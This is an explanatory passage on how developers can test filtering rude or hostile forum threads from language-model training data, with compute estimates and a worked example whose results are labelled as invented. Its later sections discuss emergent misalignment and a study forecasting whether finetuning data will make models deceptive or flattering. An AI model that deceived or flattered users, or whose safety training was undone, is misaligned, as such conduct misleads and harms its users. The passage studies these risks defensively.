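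A company can obtain its own chat logs more easily than forum threads, since it can ask its users directly. But chat logs aren't a straightforward replacement for forum threads, because one speaker in every chat is a language model. They show how people talk to an assistant, but little of how people argue with or comfort one another.

Developers also need to record where each passage came from, in case they lose permission to use it. Reflection links every stretch of training text to its source document, and it can change the data for the rest of a training run without altering the data already used. A developer can therefore drop a forum halfway through, although the model will already have learned from the threads used up to that point.

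### What does a fair experiment cost?

Tice and colleagues used about 20,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H100s to train each of their 6.9-billion-parameter models. Training a model of that size from scratch on each of four versions of a corpus would therefore take about 80,000 chip-hours. They saved one pretraining run by reusing an unfiltered model from O'Brien and colleagues, but still didn't have the budget to repeat any condition.

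A leading developer would easily have enough compute for this. Beam's pretraining took just under four weeks on 6,144 newer chips, or about 4 million chip-hours. University researchers usually need a method that uses less compute.

A developer could train a single model up to midtraining and create the different versions from there. Each model trained on 550 billion tokens, so training took about 36 hours per billion. The next table applies that rate to the three points where Tice and colleagues added their documents.

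| Where the four versions differ | Tokens per version | Chip-hours for all four |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining and midtraining | 550 billion | 80,000 |
| Midtraining only | 50 billion | 7,300 |
| A short final stage | 1 billion | 150 |

The two lower figures exclude the shared model, which a developer may already have. They are also slightly too low for midtraining, because long documents take more computing per token.

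Tests run late in training work well for trying out a new source, labels or rewritten text. But they are a poor test of removal if the shared model was already trained on the conversations being removed. For example, dropping hostile threads from midtraining can't show how the model would have turned out if it had never been trained on them.

Testing harmful text late in training can also give the wrong answer, because the bad examples that Tice and colleagues used harmed the finished model only when they were added late. Nobody has tested whether hostile conversation follows the same pattern. If it does, a developer who relies on a midtraining trial could remove threads that would have done no harm in pretraining.

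Small trials can also understate the harm done by filtering. Suppose a full training run would use every thread twice, while a small trial needs only a tenth of the threads. Removing half of all the threads doesn't hurt the small model, because plenty of fresh ones remain, but the full-sized model has to read each remaining thread four times. To avoid this, Reflection shrinks the available data in proportion to the length of each trial, so that small models repeat text as often as the final one will.

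Reflection also found that larger models benefited from looser quality filters. It sorted English web text into 20 quality tiers. The smallest models did best on the top three tiers and the largest test models on the top six, so it kept nine for Beam. This fits Mohri's argument that strict filters become less useful with scale. Neither concerns toxicity, but both are reasons for a developer to be wary of copying a strict threshold from a small experiment.

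### A worked example: rude replies on repair forums

Suppose a developer licenses 5 billion tokens from a group of home-repair forums, including the one with the boiler thread. The developer wants to build an assistant that answers repair questions and helps the forums' moderators. Its base model was not trained on data from these forums.

The developer should name each harm specifically, because "toxic" is too vague for an archive whose problems need different treatment. Phone numbers and home addresses are easy to delete, since the assistant never needs to know them. Replies that belittle beginners, such as the remark that people who cannot read a manual should not own a house, are harder to decide about. The developer could ask moderators to mark a few thousand of these replies, with the rest of the thread in view, and train a classifier on the results. It should then check which dialects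 and groups the classifier wrongly flags.

**The decision depends on whether the model must recognise rudeness.** Here it must, because moderators will ask it whether a reply is unacceptable, and it should notice when users are being rude. Recognition would matter less if the assistant only answered repair questions and a separate classifier did the moderating.

The developer can compare the options by training small models on four versions of the archive. The first keeps everything, the second puts a label in front of belittling posts, and the third removes those posts. The fourth removes the same amount of harmless text instead, to show how much of any damage comes from having less data. Ordinary web text fills the gaps in the third and fourth versions.

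Each trial mixes the archive with an equal amount of the usual training text, as Reflection does when it tests a new midtraining source, for a total of 10 billion tokens per run. Two runs of each version would take about 2,900 chip-hours on a model like the one Tice and colleagues used. An even smaller model would use less compute, but Reflection learned little from trials with fewer than 500 million active parameters. The forums would make up a far larger share of the trial than of the final corpus, so the trial would show the direction of an effect more reliably than its size.

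**The developer should apply the intended post-training to every version.** Supervised finetuning on 4 billion tokens, about what Tice and colleagues used, adds roughly 1,200 chip-hours for the eight models. This brings the total to about a twentieth of the compute for four full pretraining runs, not counting any preference training or reinforcement learning.

**Measure generation, identification and ordinary ability.** The prompts should include rude users and long conversations. The recognition test should include polite replies that endorse an insult. These invented results show how a developer might read the outcome:

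| Version of the archive | Rude replies, base model | Rude replies, finished assistant | Rude posts recognised | Repair questions correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything kept | 12% | 2.0% | 84% | 71% |
| Rude posts labelled | 4% | 1.6% | 85% | 71% |
| Rude posts removed | 5% | 1.5% | 75% | 70% |
| Harmless posts removed | 12% | 2.1% | 83% | 70% |

A developer who tested only the base models would reject the unfiltered archive immediately. After post-training, removal lowers the rate of rude replies by just half a percentage point, and even that could be chance. A common rule of thumb for the number of replies needed from each model is

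n ≈ 16 × p(1 − p) / d²

where p is the average rate and d is the difference to detect. With p at 1.75% and d at 0.5 points, n is about 11,000. A test with 1,000 replies would usually miss the difference. More replies don't help with variation between training runs, which is why each version needs at least two.

Removing rude posts lowers recognition by nine points, while removing harmless ones lowers it by one, so most of the loss comes from missing examples of rudeness. Both removals lower repair knowledge by one point, which suggests that this loss comes from having less text about repairs.

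Given these results, a developer that hosts the model itself should keep the rude posts. Labels would be worth adding if their small advantage held up in further runs, since they don't reduce recognition. If the finished assistant from the unfiltered archive had been rude 8% of the time, the developer should consider removal more seriously, perhaps with a separate classifier for the moderators.

### What if anyone can download the model?

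If the developer plans to release the weights, the finished assistant's scores are a weaker guide, because other people can undo its post-training. The developer should therefore finetune every version again, once on harmless material such as repair manuals and once on deliberately rude replies, then repeat the measurements.

Suppose after harmless finetuning, the unfiltered version gives rude replies 9% of the time, the labelled one 8% and the filtered one 4%. SafeLM's results were broadly similar: the gap vanished after safety training and then returned. The filtered archive now looks better, because many people who download the model will adapt it for harmless purposes without repeating the safety training. The developer could release the filtered version and give moderators a separate classifier trained on the rude posts.

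Labels are also less appealing when people can download the model, because anyone who does can put the marker for rude text in the prompt.

Filtering probably wouldn't stop a person who wants a rude chatbot. Insults need no special knowledge, so finetuning on a few thousand of them would probably make the model rude whether or not its pretraining data had been filtered. The developer has to decide whether it wants to prevent accidental rudeness or deliberate misuse, and removal helps mainly with accidental rudeness.

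A hosted service can refuse questions about making a weapon and check its answers, but these safeguards disappear once others control the model. If a few threads explain how to make one, removing them before pretraining is then better, because specific knowledge that was filtered out can take much longer to add back through finetuning. Removal works only if the rest of the corpus doesn't contain the same instructions.

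Some developers would ask whether removing conversations makes any difference when other open models can already provide the same facts. Reflection judged Beam's risks relative to comparable open-weight models and found no material increase. Beam answered 48.5% of questions correctly on a molecular biology test, well above a 33% reference score for human experts, but seven of the 12 comparison models scored higher. This is a reasonable way to judge one release, but if every developer reasons this way, none of them has much reason to start filtering.

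### Can developers predict problems before finetuning?

Developers also have to choose and check the conversations they use in post-training, even after careful pretraining. Finetuning on data with one narrow flaw, such as bad medical advice, can make a model misbehave much more widely. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, and Tice and colleagues found that adding good examples of AI behaviour in pretraining did not prevent it.

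In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) tried to predict such problems from the data before training. Their forecaster takes a model, a finetuning dataset and a type of failure, such as deception or flattery, and estimates the probability that finetuning will make that failure significantly more common. To find the actual outcomes, they finetuned 17 models on 32 datasets and tested them for 16 failures with multiple-choice questions, which gave them more than 5,000 forecasting questions.

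The forecaster combines four pieces of information:

log(p / (1 − p)) = w₀ + w₁α + w₂γ + w₃B + w₄b

Here p is the predicted probability, and the weights w come from earlier finetuning results. The base rate α is how often that type of failure appeared in those results. An AI auditor reads a sample of the dataset, and a second model uses the auditor's report to score how consistently the data encourages the failure (γ). B is the highest γ for any of the failures, and b is how often the model already fails before finetuning.

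A dataset that strongly encourages any one kind of bad behaviour tends to cause other kinds as well, so a developer should check it for more than the failure it seems most likely to cause.

Chen and colleagues tested the forecaster on datasets and stronger models that it hadn't seen. Given one case where the failure appeared and one where it didn't, it gave the first a higher probability about 80% of the time. Leading language models scored 48% to 65% when simply asked for a forecast. The average squared error of the forecaster's probabilities was 0.134, compared with about 0.17 for always predicting 22%, the approximate share of cases where failures appeared. The forecaster is therefore useful but far from reliable.

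Chen and colleagues then used the forecasts to filter 1,000 examples from UltraChat, a collection of machine-written conversations. All 1,000 had already passed OpenAI's content moderation. An AI classifier took each example and the forecast as input and removed the examples it classified as harmful. They compared this with no filtering, with the same kind of classifier without forecasts, and with deleting half the examples at random.

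Filtering with forecasts led to the least added misalignment on multiple-choice questions in all four models tested, tying with the ordinary classifier in one. Results were mixed when it was compared with randomly deleting the same number of examples. This is an important weakness because it is unclear how much of the benefit came from choosing the right examples.

The results were also unclear in open-ended conversations, where an automated auditor tried to provoke bad behaviour from GPT-4.1. The model's score for concerning behaviour rose by 0.09 after filtering with forecasts, 0.12 after ordinary filtering and 0.13 with no filtering. The margins of error for the 0.09 and 0.13 figures overlap. Chen and colleagues suggest that the forecaster may have learned to predict answers to multiple-choice questions better than it predicts behaviour. It also rates whole datasets, while filtering requires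 rating individual examples.

The study covered supervised finetuning on sets of about 1,000 examples and did not test pretraining data. The developer of the repair assistant could use a forecaster like this to screen its post-training conversations and still test the finished model. It would still need the training trials for the forum archive, because a sample of a few hundred posts may be a poor guide to the effect of 5 billion tokens mixed with trillions of others. Chen and colleagues propose extending their method to pretraining by making forecasts from early versions of a model, which could let a developer stop a bad run early.
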